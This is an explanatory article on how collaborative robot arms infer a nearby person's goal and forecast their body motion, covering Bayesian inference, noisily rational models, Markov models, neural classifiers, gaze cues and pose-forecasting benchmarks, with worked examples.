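# How Robots Infer Human Intent in Shared Physical Workspaces

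## What a robot working beside a person has to infer

Collaborative robots are robot arms that share a workspace with people, with no fence in between. To be useful without hitting anyone, such a robot must estimate what the person next to it is doing and is about to do. Part of this is intent inference, which means estimating the person's goal from observable evidence such as hand movement, gaze and progress in the task. The goal is the object, place or task outcome that the current movement serves. The rest is motion forecasting, which means predicting where parts of the person's body will be over the next few seconds or less.

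Suppose a person and a robot arm are building a small cart at one table. The person fetches parts from bins and sets them down, and the robot joins them, using a rivet gun for axles and a wrench for wheels. The cart's floor lies on the table with one axle in place, and the person's hand has just left it and is moving toward the bins. The robot has to infer whether the person is trying to finish the undercarriage or replace an axle that went on crooked, whether they will pick up an axle or a wheel next, and where their hand will be in half a second.

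If the robot wrongly guesses which part a person will need next, it fetches the wrong tool and wastes a few seconds, but a wrong guess about where the person's hand will move can injure them. Knowing the part isn't enough to predict the hand's path. A person reaching for a wheel may reach over the robot's forearm or around it, with the elbow high or low. The start of the hand's path may not identify the part either, because if the two bins stand side by side, the first 20 cm look the same for both.

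### Goals, features and motion

Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, sort the research along similar lines. Their "intentions and goals" range from a strategy for the whole team (everyone takes equal turns) to an activity goal (attach the red leg to the table next) to a spatial goal (put the tool in the top-left spot). Motion covers the path a person will take or the next position of the hand. They also include collaborative features, which are facts about the person, such as fatigue, skill or trust in the robot, that affect many actions at once. Researchers can estimate these features from measurements. Lee and Moray, in early work that the review cites, predicted almost 80% of the variance in people's trust ratings from the machine's failures and performance alone. Other groups estimate mental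 workload from the intervals between heartbeats and adjust the speed and smoothness of the robot's motion accordingly.

The categories overlap in practice. Some systems infer the goal first and then generate a body movement to match it. Others first classify the movement, such as reaching or installing, and use that to infer the goal. Researchers have also begun to test the two together. *Gaze2HOI* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 7,429 short first-person video windows that links each hand's next action to its future 3D path.

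Researchers use the word "intention" for different things. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, count a desired trajectory as the lowest level of intent, with goals and roles such as leader or follower above it and plans and preferences at the top. In INTERACT, a system described in *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* (2025), intent means a sequence of future positions of nine upper-body joints, which is a motion forecast. Researchers can check a forecast of the hand's position half a second later against where the hand went. Because they can't observe an intention directly, a system's score for inferring one depends on what its designers chose to record as the right answer. Hoffman and colleagues observe that most designers settle for a choice among a few goals, positions or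 strategies. Models from the 1990s had tried to represent false beliefs and conditional plans.

People also adapt to the robot. Someone who sees the arm swing towards the axles may leave that side of the table to it and fetch a wheel instead, so the robot's response to a prediction can make the prediction false. INTERACT partly addresses this by making its forecast of the person depend on the robot's planned motion. Most systems don't do this, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that inferences about people quickly become outdated as a result.

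### The time budget

A hand making a brisk reach at 2 metres per second moves 20 cm in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay in the robot's response matters. *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* describes an assembly system whose overhead camera delivered ten images a second, so the hand could be 20 cm from where the latest image showed it before any computing began. The review also describes a neural network that infers a person's intention from the forces on a shared object. It took 0.103 seconds to respond, during which the hand would move another 21 cm. If the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to brake (an assumed figure, since braking time varies with speed and load), the hand travels 60 cm more. The total is about a metre, which is longer than a person's arm, and the robot also moves while it brakes.

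These delays come from different machines, and a single robot need not have all of them. Starting a new motion can take even longer. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016), an arm serving ingredients took 0.48 seconds on average to find a valid path to an item and start moving. The person can't be relied on to compensate for the delay either. According to *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, human vision needs roughly 50 to 75 milliseconds just to process motion, and in that time something moving at the same speed travels 10 to 15 cm.

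Keeping the robot further from the person gives it time to stop, and safety standards formalise this as the protective separation distance. Prediction can reduce the distance needed. If the robot and person are approaching each other at 2 m/s, starting to brake 0.3 seconds earlier reduces it by 60 cm.

### The cues and when they appear

How much time a robot can gain depends on what its sensors pick up, and when. Gregori, Cognolato and colleagues (2019), in *On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping*, timed the events in a reach to find out how gaze might help control a prosthetic hand. Their comparison group of 30 able-bodied people wore eye-tracking glasses and forearm sensors while grasping mugs, keys, screwdrivers and other household objects on spoken instruction. Chained together, the median intervals for that group give roughly this timetable:

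| Event | Time after the eyes start to move |
|---|---|
| Head starts to turn | 0.02 s |
| Arm starts to move | 0.14 s |
| Gaze lands on the object | 0.16 s |
| Forearm muscles tighten | 0.22 s |
| Hand reaches the object | 0.72 s |

Medians of separate intervals do not add up exactly, and the timing varies widely from one reach to the next. The gap between the gaze landing and the hand arriving was 0.32 to 0.84 seconds in the middle half of the trials. The head quite often moved before the eyes did.

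Gaze, then, precedes the grasp by over half a second but the arm's movement by only about 140 milliseconds. *Effect of terminal accuracy requirements on temporal gaze-hand coordination* reports nearly the same lead, 145 milliseconds, for fast pointing. Gaze data speeds up prediction by a similar amount. In *Anticipation in Human-Robot Cooperation*, Schydlo, Rakovic and colleagues (2018) trained one neural network on body pose and another on pose plus gaze, and the second identified the correct action 92 milliseconds sooner. A hand at full speed travels 18 cm in that time, so the gain is worth having if the worker will tolerate an eye tracker.

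How far gaze leads action depends on the task. In the robot demonstrations that *Gaze Prompts* (2026) analyses, gaze settled on the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the robot's gripper closed, and on the place to put it 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened. The longer interval can include part of the reach, so it doesn't measure foresight alone. But *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* notes that when people try to intercept a moving target they cannot predict, they may keep their eyes close to the target instead of looking ahead of it.

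Posture also shifts early. When someone moves an arm, muscles elsewhere in the body brace to keep them balanced. *Difference in the Electromyographic Onset of the Deep and Superficial Multifidus* puts this activity between 100 milliseconds before and 50 milliseconds after the arm muscle activates. Electrodes can detect it, but a camera can't detect anything until the person visibly moves. In seated children, *Trunk, head and pelvis interactions in healthy children* found that the head started moving before the arm in every reaching task and the trunk in most tasks, though not in every child.

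The path of the hand becomes informative only as the movement unfolds. Schydlo and colleagues recorded six actions: placing an object or giving it to someone, each to the left, centre or right. In the example they show, the movement lasted about two seconds. Their network started with equal probabilities for the six actions and settled on the correct one just under halfway through the movement.

A robot can use the stage of the task to infer what a person will do next before the person moves. If both axles are on the cart, the next part is probably a wheel. Task stage can be more informative than everything the person's body shows. Dell'Oca and colleagues, whose work appears in *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics*, predicted people's moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of stacked discs, with over 95% accuracy. The positions of eyes, nose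 and hands added very little beyond the state of the puzzle. But the puzzle has so few legal moves that it makes task stage look more useful than it generally is.

Speech and applied force are more explicit signals of intent, but they come late. Using recorded conversations, Huang and Mutlu could predict from gaze alone which ingredient a person would ask for, with 76% accuracy, about 1.8 seconds before the request. Cardona and colleagues judge that force gives the clearest view of what a partner wants in the next moment, but a robot that relies on it cannot infer intent until the person is already pushing.

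### Combining the cues: Bayes' rule

None of these cues is reliable alone. Cardona and colleagues describe systems that form a first guess from the early cues and correct it with the later ones. Bayes' rule is the standard method for this.

It works on a probability distribution, a list of the possible goals with a number for each, the numbers adding up to one. Back at the cart table, suppose earlier carts suggest a 70% chance that the person will fetch an axle next and a 30% chance of a wheel. This starting distribution is the prior. Now the hand bends to the right. Suppose it does that in 20% of reaches for an axle and 80% of reaches for a wheel; these figures are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, giving 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the axle and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the wheel, and then divides both by their sum so that they add up to one again. The axle drops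 to 37% and the wheel rises to 63%. This new distribution is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next observation. If the person's gaze then lands on the wheel bin, which happens in, say, 10% of reaches for an axle and 60% of reaches for a wheel, the wheel climbs to 91%. In symbols:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(evidence)

The likelihoods come from either recorded data or a theory of behaviour, such as the noisily rational model, in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal efficiently. Hoffman and colleagues consider it a strength of Bayesian methods that their assumptions are explicit and easy to interpret, and a weakness that the answer depends heavily on those assumptions. The example assumes that hand path and gaze are independent evidence, but the eyes guide the hand, so 91% is probably too high. It also assumes that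 the person is reaching for either the axle or the wheel, so a reach for a coffee cup would still count as a reach for one of them.

### Why robots anticipate at all

*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) simulates a factory where a person and a robot build a cart together. Two people who repeat a job together learn to coordinate their actions, but people and robots at the time mostly took rigid turns. Hoffman and Breazeal wanted the robot to fetch a tool before the person had put down the part that needed it. Their program counted how often each state of the workbench had led to each tool, turned the counts into probabilities, and compared the expected time for acting early with the expected time for waiting.

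Whether the program fetched a tool early depended on both its confidence and how much walking a wrong guess would cause. With a simulated partner who always brought the cart's body after its floor, the program began fetching the welder in advance on the fifth trial. At another point in the assembly, it still did not fetch the wrench early after 31 consistent trials, because the tools lay on opposite sides of the workbench and a wrong guess would have meant too much walking.

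In the experiment with real people, 27 usable participants built ten carts each, with either the anticipating robot or one that only reacted. Anticipation significantly improved people's best times, but not their average over the ten carts. It had more effect on how the work felt and flowed. With the anticipating robot, person and robot moved at the same time for 32% of the trial instead of 23%, and the rating of the robot's contribution to fluency was 5.7 instead of 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Several participants with the reactive robot complained that it failed to predict them, though nobody had told them the study was about prediction. Some people noticed the anticipating robot changing its behaviour and tried new building orders to work out what it was doing, which disrupted the regularity it was learning from. Hoffman and Breazeal's later study, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for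 Human-Robot Joint Practice*, did find a significant gain in efficiency, though, oddly, people working with the anticipating robot also blamed themselves more.

Huang and Mutlu tested the idea on a real robot arm. Twenty-four people ordered fruit smoothies aloud from a menu of twelve fruits. The robot tracked their gaze and moved partway towards the fruit it predicted, but did not grasp it until they spoke. Live accuracy fell to 56%, against about 10% for chance, partly because people sometimes asked for a fruit they had not visibly looked at. The arm still grasped the right fruit 2.5 seconds sooner on average than one that reacted only to speech, because wrong guesses were often the neighbouring fruit and a partial movement was easy to redirect. Not everyone liked the robot's anticipation, and one participant found it "freaky" that it seemed to know what they wanted.

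Research has since spread well beyond the assembly table. Hoffman and colleagues cover handovers, assistive arms that complete a disabled user's imprecise commands, robots that move among pedestrians, and machines that help with bathing, dressing and feeding. Researchers now pursue this work for safety as well as fluency. According to a 2026 review summarised in Monash University's *Safer, smarter human-robot teamwork in Industry 5.0*, combining physical models of movement with models learned from data is likely to give the best results on factory floors. Routine industrial use is still some way off. *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* finds that researchers often test their systems in narrow or virtual settings, and that many of these systems are too slow or need too much computing power for a working production line. It also finds that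 a model trained on one task or a few users often does poorly with other workers.

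## Inferring which goal a movement serves

The likelihoods in the cart example were invented. A real robot has to learn them from recordings of people reaching, or derive them without recordings from a theory of how people choose their movements.

### The noisily rational model

The usual theory is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. In it, the probability that a person in situation s, with goal G, takes action a is

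P(a | s, G) = exp(β × Q(s, a, G)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, G))

Q is a score for how well the action serves the goal, counting both the action itself and the best way to finish afterwards. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number and gives better actions disproportionately more weight. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one. The model confidence, β, sets how much a difference in score matters. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability.

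For a reach, the simplest cost is distance. An action is then a short step of the hand, and its score is minus the length of the step plus the straight-line distance left to the goal:

Q = −(step length + distance left after the step)

A step's detour is its length plus the distance to the goal after it, minus the distance to the goal before it. The detour is zero for a step straight towards the goal and positive for any other step. The distance to the goal before the step is the same for every step the hand could take from that point, so subtracting it doesn't change the probabilities. The probability of a step is therefore proportional to exp(−β × detour).

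### From single steps to a path

The likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the detours add up. In that sum, the distance left after one step cancels the distance left before the next, and only the two ends of the path remain:

extra distance = path so far + straight remainder − direct route from the start

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

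P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × extra distance for G)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The robot computes the right-hand side for each goal and divides by the total.

This derivation ignores the denominator in each step's probability, which is a sum over all the steps the hand could have taken. In open space, with the goals many steps away, the denominator is nearly the same for every goal and cancels out. It doesn't cancel close to a goal, or beside an obstacle that blocks the way to one goal but not the other, so the formula is only approximate there.

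The robot must subtract the length of the direct route to each goal from that goal's total, because otherwise it would favour the nearer goal before the hand had moved. After the subtraction, the extra distance starts at zero for every goal, so the posterior starts out equal to the prior.

### Two cups

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) on a table, with coordinates in metres. Cup A is at (−0.3, 0.4) and cup B is at (0.3, 0.4), and the robot initially treats them as equally likely goals. The hand moves in a straight line to (0.1, 0.2).

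| Distance in metres | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| Path so far | 0.2236 | 0.2236 |
| Straight remainder | 0.4472 | 0.2828 |
| Direct route from the start | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Extra distance | 0.1708 | 0.0064 |

Passing through this point adds 6 mm to the trip to B and 17 cm to the trip to A. The probability the robot should assign to B after this movement depends on β, and is about 0.54 at β = 1, 0.84 at β = 10 and 0.99 at β = 30. Because β multiplies a distance, its unit here is "per metre". At β = 10, every extra 10 cm divides a goal's likelihood by about 2.7. At β = 30, every extra 3.3 cm has the same effect.

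A good value of β reflects how directly people reach in that workspace. If β is too low, the robot keeps waiting when it already has good evidence, and if it is too high, the robot becomes overconfident. For example, someone who swings right to clear the robot's forearm on the way to cup A also passes through (0.1, 0.2), and at β = 30 the robot then assigns 99% probability to the wrong cup. Some robots estimate β during operation instead of using a fixed value.

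β also sets how much the movement counts against the prior. If the stage of the task makes cup A nine times as likely as B, then at β = 10 the movement raises B only from 10% to 37%, and A stays ahead. At β = 30 it raises B to 94%.

The formula also applies when a person guesses where a robot arm is going. Under the formula, an indirect path could come from a careless person with the expected goal or a careful person with a different one, and movement alone may not be enough to tell which.

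Models can also assume that people minimize something other than distance. Hoffman and colleagues describe a method by Zanchettin and Rocco that assumes people keep the curvature of the hand's path low. The method compares the hand's direction of movement with the direction expected for each target. Jayasuriya, Hu and colleagues, in *A 3D Vector Field and Gaze Data Fusion Framework*, assume that people move as smoothly as possible. Their method extrapolates the hand's path to likely end points and combines the result with where the person is looking, using little or no training data.

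When a robot infers a person's goal by comparing their movement with alternatives, it should consider only alternatives the person can make. Jonnavittula and Losey apply the noisily rational model to an assistive robot arm that learns from demonstrations by disabled users. Their method compares each demonstration with the others that user could have given. If a clumsy path is the best the user can make, its clumsiness gives no information about the goal.

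### When the goal changes

The path formula assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout. If they change their mind halfway, the first half of the path still counts as evidence for the old goal. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* that a model that assumes a fixed goal can settle on one too early, before the person moves on to the next part of the task.

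Their solution is to let the goal change between updates. The person keeps the same goal with probability κ, and otherwise switches to one of the others, all equally likely. Before each new piece of evidence, the robot blends its posterior accordingly. For two goals:

P(A next) = κ × P(A now) + (1 − κ) × P(B now)

It then multiplies by the likelihood of the latest stretch of movement, as usual.

Suppose a robot gives cup B a probability of 99.9% when the person changes their mind and goes for A, and each new observation is five times as likely under A as under B. A robot that assumes a fixed goal needs five observations before it rates A as more likely. One that allows for goal changes, with κ = 0.95, needs only two, because the blending step always restores the probability of A to at least 5%. But two misleading measurements in a row can then make the robot switch its prediction when the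 person hasn't changed goals.

Huang and colleagues' system tracks a person's goals at several levels at once. In their assembly task, a person lines up pairs of parts and a robot arm pushes each pair together. The robot estimates which pair the person is working on, and whether they are working independently or want to take hold of the arm and guide it, for example after a failed assembly. It also checks for signs that it has wrongly inferred a request for guidance, and returns to its own work if it finds them. In their user study, the system outperformed the alternatives on trust, satisfaction and how well the robot matched people's intentions. Huang and colleagues assume people choose their goals regardless of what the robot does, which is doubtful at a shared table.

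### Goals in a task sequence

The order of the work makes some switches more likely than others. Someone who has just fitted the second axle, for example, will probably fetch a wheel next. A hidden Markov model accounts for this by replacing the single number κ, which treats every switch as equally likely, with a table of probabilities, one for each move from one goal or stage to another. The stage is "hidden" because the robot can only infer it from evidence. "Markov" means that the next stage depends on the current one and not on how the person got there. As before, the robot alternates between blending its probabilities, now using the table, and multiplying them by the likelihoods.

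A robot can infer something broader than a target object, such as its partner's strategy. In work that Hoffman and colleagues review, Zhao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to find high-level strategies in recordings of people cooking together. During collaboration, the robot gave more weight to the strategies that best explained its partner's actions.

The Markov assumption fails if the current stage leaves out too much. If the stage is just "fitting a wheel", the model can't distinguish the first wheel from the fourth. *I-Planner* (Park, Park and Manocha, 2016) avoids this by using a checklist of every action that the person and the robot have completed. Like Hoffman and Breazeal's program, it turns counts from demonstrations into probabilities, here for the person's next action given the checklist and the current action. A task with 20 actions has about a million possible checklists,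 but people follow only a few sensible orders, so the demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the checklists. If a checklist never came up in a demonstration, there are no counts from which to predict the next action.

A Markov decision process also represents choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. It can model the person, extending the noisily rational model to the whole task. Q then includes the rewards of all later steps, which can explain why someone reaches past the nearest part for one they need first. The same kind of process can be used to choose the robot's next action. Park and colleagues have the robot learn by trial and error which action is best for each checklist, using a reward that accounts for the predicted human action and the time lost avoiding the person.

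If the state includes the person's goal, the robot can't fully observe the state, so the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot keeps a posterior over the goals and chooses the action with the best expected result. It can therefore choose an action that is fairly useful under every likely goal over one that is ideal under a single goal but harmful under the rest. In a system by Cramer and colleagues, also in the review, the hidden variable is the assembly order the person has in mind, and each part they pick up is evidence about it.

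These models quickly come to require a lot of computation. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) includes the assigned task, the distance between person and robot, the person's emotional state, and what each of them is doing. It describes the task and each of the two activities with the same two variables. If each variable can take only five values, the paper's formula gives 562,500 states. The model was tried in simulation.

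### Learning from recorded reaches

Human reaches curve, speed up and slow down in ways that depend on the person's arm and the layout of the table, so they aren't just straight lines with random wobble. A classifier can learn these patterns from recordings without anyone having to write down a cost function.

In *Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation Planning Using Early Prediction of Human Motion* (2013), Mainprice and Berenson used a Kinect, a consumer depth camera, to record 25 reaches to each of eight positions on a table. For each position they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the postures in those reaches as a blend of 20 bell-shaped clusters. To classify a new reach, they computed its likelihood under each model and scaled the eight likelihoods to sum to one, which gives the probability of each position if all are equally likely beforehand. They tested each reach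 on models trained without it. The classifier chose the correct position half the time with 43% of the movement observed, about 80% of the time with 60% observed, and 92% of the time with 80% observed, by which point most of the robot's time to react had gone. The study used only a simulated robot.

A Gaussian mixture ignores the order of measurements, so a reach played backwards would get the same likelihood. Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah (2015) used the order in *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks*. For each moment of a typical reach to each target, their program stores the hand's average position and how much it varies. It stretches or compresses a new movement in time to line it up with each stored reach, then scores how far the hand is from the average, relative to the usual variation. It adds a prior from the task to this score.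 The program averages the scores from all the time steps, whereas strict use of Bayes' rule would add them up. Averaging has an effect like lowering β and stops 120 nearly identical measurements a second from counting as independent evidence.

The main test had four objects in a row, 25 to 30 cm apart, and three starting positions, which made twelve kinds of reach. With seven demonstrations of each, the program identified the right kind 73% of the time after a fifth of the movement and 90% of the time after 43%.

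Much of that improvement over 50% came from the set-up. When Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah ran a Gaussian mixture on their own data, it scored 86% after 43% of the movement. Their motion-capture system took four times as many measurements a second as the Kinect, and the starting position alone may have narrowed twelve possibilities to four. Keeping the order mattered most early in the movement. The Gaussian mixture scored only 57% after a fifth of the movement, but was slightly ahead by 60% of the movement.

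The study also simulated task predictors of different accuracy to test how much a task prior helps. With twelve possibilities, combining movement with a predictor that was right 10% or 20% of the time gave worse results than using movement alone. A predictor that was right more than 30% of the time improved the results, especially at the start of the reach, when the hand's movement gives little information about the goal.

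In the final test, a two-armed PR2 robot used the program live while sorting parts into bins beside a person. The program had to predict the person's bin about 0.4 seconds into each reach, and the robot then went to a different one. The prediction was right in 16 of 20 trials with the bins in a row and 14 of 20 with the bins in a grid. The training reaches came from the same person who did the task, so the trials don't show how well the program would work with someone else.

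With neural networks, researchers don't have to choose a form for the model. In *Early Prediction of Human Intention for Human–Robot Collaboration Using Transformer Network* (2024), Zhang, Tian and colleagues tracked an operator's right arm during 232 reaches for eight screws while a robot moved through the same space. The screws sat in pairs at four locations. They trained a transformer, which weighs every moment of the movement against every other, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence forwards and backwards. Given the whole reach, the transformer identified the location every time. Identifying the exact screw was harder, and both networks confused some screws with their neighbours.

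Cutting off the end of each recorded reach improved the models' accuracy. The paths to two neighbouring screws differed at the beginning and almost overlapped at the end, so the later data diluted the useful early data. Zhang and colleagues chose where to cut each recording with a hidden Markov model, which labelled intent "uncertain" or "certain" based on how far the arm's joints had moved from their starting positions. With the shortened recordings, the transformer's best accuracy rose by 2% and the LSTM's by 6%. But the test set held only about 70 reaches, so a gain of 2% is one or two reaches.

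### Adding the eyes

People usually look at an object before their hand reaches it. *Comparison of LSTM, Transformers, and MLP-mixer neural networks* (Pettersson and Falkman, 2023) tried to predict reaches without tracking the hand. The 21 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and reached for boxes that lit up one at a time. The networks had to identify the direction of the reach using only gaze direction, pupil size and head position.

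To measure how certain a network was, Pettersson and Falkman ran each prediction repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. They accepted a prediction only if its scores were high on average and varied little. Of the best transformer's accepted predictions, 83% were correct, compared with 71% for their earlier LSTM. In 80% of the movements, at least one prediction was correct. The 80% figure is generous because it includes movements in which the network also made wrong predictions, and a robot can't tell at the time which prediction is correct.

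In three quarters of the movements that the transformer got right, its first correct answer came with more than 19% of the movement left. For an average movement of about 1.4 seconds, 19% is 0.27 seconds, slightly less than the 0.3 seconds assumed earlier for the arm to brake. A lit box also gives people one obvious thing to look at, which a cluttered workbench doesn't.

Tracking both the eyes and the hand may work better than tracking either alone. Pettersson and Falkman cite a 2016 system by Ravichandar and colleagues that used a Kinect to capture both and predicted the target with over 80% accuracy after 40% of the reach.

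| Study | Task | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainprice and Berenson | 8 positions on a table | Not stated | 50% after 43% of the movement, 92% after 80% |
| Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah | 4 objects, 3 starting positions | One, who also supplied the training data | 73% after 20%, 90% after 43%, 98% after 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 screws in 4 pairs | One operator | 100% for the pair after the full movement; best for the single screw with the end cut off |
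| Pettersson and Falkman | Lit boxes in virtual reality | 21 | 83% of confident predictions, at any point in the movement |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the number of targets, the spacing and the sensors all differ.

Most of these classifiers need a fixed list of targets, but the network that Ha, Cho and colleagues (2026) present in *Int3DNet* doesn't. It uses a 3D scan of the surroundings and the person's recent head and hand movements to score how likely the person is to interact with each point in the scan, up to 1.5 seconds ahead. They designed it for mixed-reality headsets, many of which don't track the eyes, so it uses the direction of the head instead of gaze. A robot could use the same kind of scores to find out which parts of a table to leave free.

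### Language and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can describe what a person is trying to achieve, which a map of likely contact points doesn't show. They don't need to choose the goal from a preset list. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose several possible goals from a video, such as "make coffee" or "heat water for tea", and a second to pick the one that best explains what the person does. This resembles Bayesian inference, except that a model also generates the list of goals. The system reached up to 80% accuracy on two sets of test videos, 30% above the baseline and matching human accuracy. The videos show everyday activities, so the score doesn't measure how early in a reach the system could identify the part a worker wants.

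Tests with robot arms have mostly used more explicit cues. The system in *GIVE* (2026) sends two images of the person to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model now well behind the newest ones. It prompts the model to describe the gesture, the object it concerns and the arm's next action. For instance, if the person holds out an open hand, the arm should hand over the object. People make such gestures to be understood, so they should be easier to interpret than an ordinary reach.

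*IntentionVLA* (2025) uses instructions that only imply what the person wants. Each scene has five objects, and the robot has to work out which two the instruction implies. The system outperformed the models it was compared with, including in tests with new objects, unfamiliar instructions, and real human hands instead of a model hand.

A robot that needed no instruction would be more useful to a worker in the middle of a task. The assembly assistant in *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) can interpret vague requests such as "move a little more to the left", but it waits for the person to make them. The paper acknowledges that having to ask can be mentally tiring, and leaves anticipating the next step to future work.

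Delay is another problem. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes a robot hand that picks up cubes and passes them to a person. It runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text directly into robot movements. On a laptop with a powerful graphics card, the delay from input to action was about 0.3 seconds, which the people working with it found "marginally acceptable". In the household grasps that Gregori and colleagues timed, the hand reached the object a little under 0.6 seconds after the arm started moving, so a 0.3-second delay is about half of that time.

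### Data, speed and transparency

| Method | What it needs in advance | Time per estimate | Hand travel at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path formula | Positions of the goals and a value for β | Negligible | Negligible |
| Time-series classifier of Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah | 7 recorded reaches of each kind | 5 ms | 1 cm |
| Gaze network of Pettersson and Falkman | About 1,400 recorded movements | 31 ms | 6 cm |
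| Vision-language-action model in *Robotic Assistant* | A large pretrained model, plus demonstrations by remote control | 300 ms | 60 cm |

The last figure includes the time taken to turn the model's output into a robot movement, which the others leave out, and the methods ran on different hardware. Even so, the gap is large enough to affect how each method can be used. A robot can run the path formula or the time-series classifier on every new measurement of the hand, while a model that takes 0.3 seconds can make only one or two estimates per reach.

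Hoffman and colleagues judge that neural networks are more accurate than basic hidden Markov models and Markov decision processes. But the networks need more data, and good data about people is hard to collect, especially for a task as specific as one assembly job. They are also hard or impossible to interpret. When the path formula picks the wrong cup, an engineer can check whether the error came from the prior, β or the assumption that people take short routes, but a neural network has no comparable set of parts to check. A vision-language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

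A robot can also combine these methods. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding language models to GUIDER, a program that estimates what the operator of a mobile robot arm wants. A vision-language model scores how relevant each visible object is to the operator's stated mission, and a text-only model ranks the objects by name. The scores serve as a prior, and the robot starts to help once its combined belief in one goal passes a threshold. At the cart table, the robot could use a vision-language model between steps to predict from the half-built cart that wheels come next, then apply the path formula to the hand's movement.

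## Forecasting where the body will move

A robot that has worked out which cup someone is reaching for still needs a motion forecast to keep clear of their arm. A forecasting program takes in the 3D positions of the person's joints, a term researchers use loosely for any point they track on the body, usually over the last 0.4 to 2 seconds. It returns each joint's position throughout roughly the next second, ideally with probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues find that work on predicting people in human–robot teams mostly stays within such short horizons.

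### From camera images to a forecast

The first step is pose estimation, working out where the joints are now. Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues (2022), in *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, filmed 20 operators at a workbench with a robot arm for a dataset called CHICO. Three colour cameras recorded at 25 frames a second, and software combined their views to locate 15 joints in 3D, with an average error of 25 mm per joint.

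Forecasting can be fairly simple. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates to siMLPe, a small neural network introduced in *Back to MLP* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2022). Each coordinate of each joint traces a curve over the past two seconds. The program first uses a standard operation, the discrete cosine transform, to rewrite every curve as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. The slow waves carry most of the movement, and the fast ones carry much of the measurement noise.

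The network then works on the strengths of these waves. Its first layer mixes the joints, making each output a weighted sum of all the joints' coordinates. Further layers mix the waves, and the last layer mixes the joints again. Reversing the transform turns the result back into curves that give each joint's future displacement from its last observed position, so an output of zero means that the person stays still.

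siMLPe uses only weighted sums and a step that keeps the numbers in a standard range, and it has about 140,000 learned weights. Guo and colleagues compare it with a network by Mao and colleagues that has 23 times as many. Mao's network uses attention to find earlier stretches of the motion history that resemble the latest movement, and bases its forecast on what followed them.

So far the output is one path per joint. SPARC adds a covariance, which describes how far the true path is likely to be from the forecast and which errors tend to occur together. If the wrist is ahead of its forecast, the elbow probably is too, and both will probably still be ahead a tenth of a second later. For 22 joints and 25 time steps, a full covariance has about 1.4 million separate entries. SPARC computes it from 327 numbers by combining one part that relates errors at different times with another that relates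 errors in connected joints. This simplification makes the uncertainty around a joint equally large in every direction, which suits reaching poorly because when a hand starts late or moves fast, the forecast error is mostly along the hand's path.

Computing time is rarely the obstacle to forecasting movement. Sampieri and colleagues' network takes 2.3 milliseconds to make a forecast. In that time, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels about half a centimetre.

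### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the mean per-joint position error. For J joints at one future moment, it is

error = (1 ÷ J) × Σ ‖predicted position of joint j − true position of joint j‖

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance and the sum runs over all joints. Researchers then average over all the test movements.

The best-known test is Human3.6M, a set of motion-capture recordings of everyday actions such as walking, eating and talking on the phone. Guo and colleagues give these errors in millimetres:

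| Forecast | 80 ms ahead | 400 ms ahead | 1 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 23.8 | 88.2 | 136.6 |
| Attention network of Mao and colleagues | 10.4 | 58.3 | 112.1 |
| siMLPe | 9.6 | 57.3 | 109.4 |

siMLPe removes 60% of the error of simply repeating the last pose at 80 ms, 35% at 400 ms and only 20% at one second.

These are reference figures from 2022, and comparing them with figures from other papers is risky. Sampieri and colleagues also tested repeating the last pose on Human3.6M and got an error of 153.3 mm at one second instead of 136.6 mm. The method involves no learning, so the difference must come from how the two groups set up the test. This difference is larger than the gap between most of the networks.

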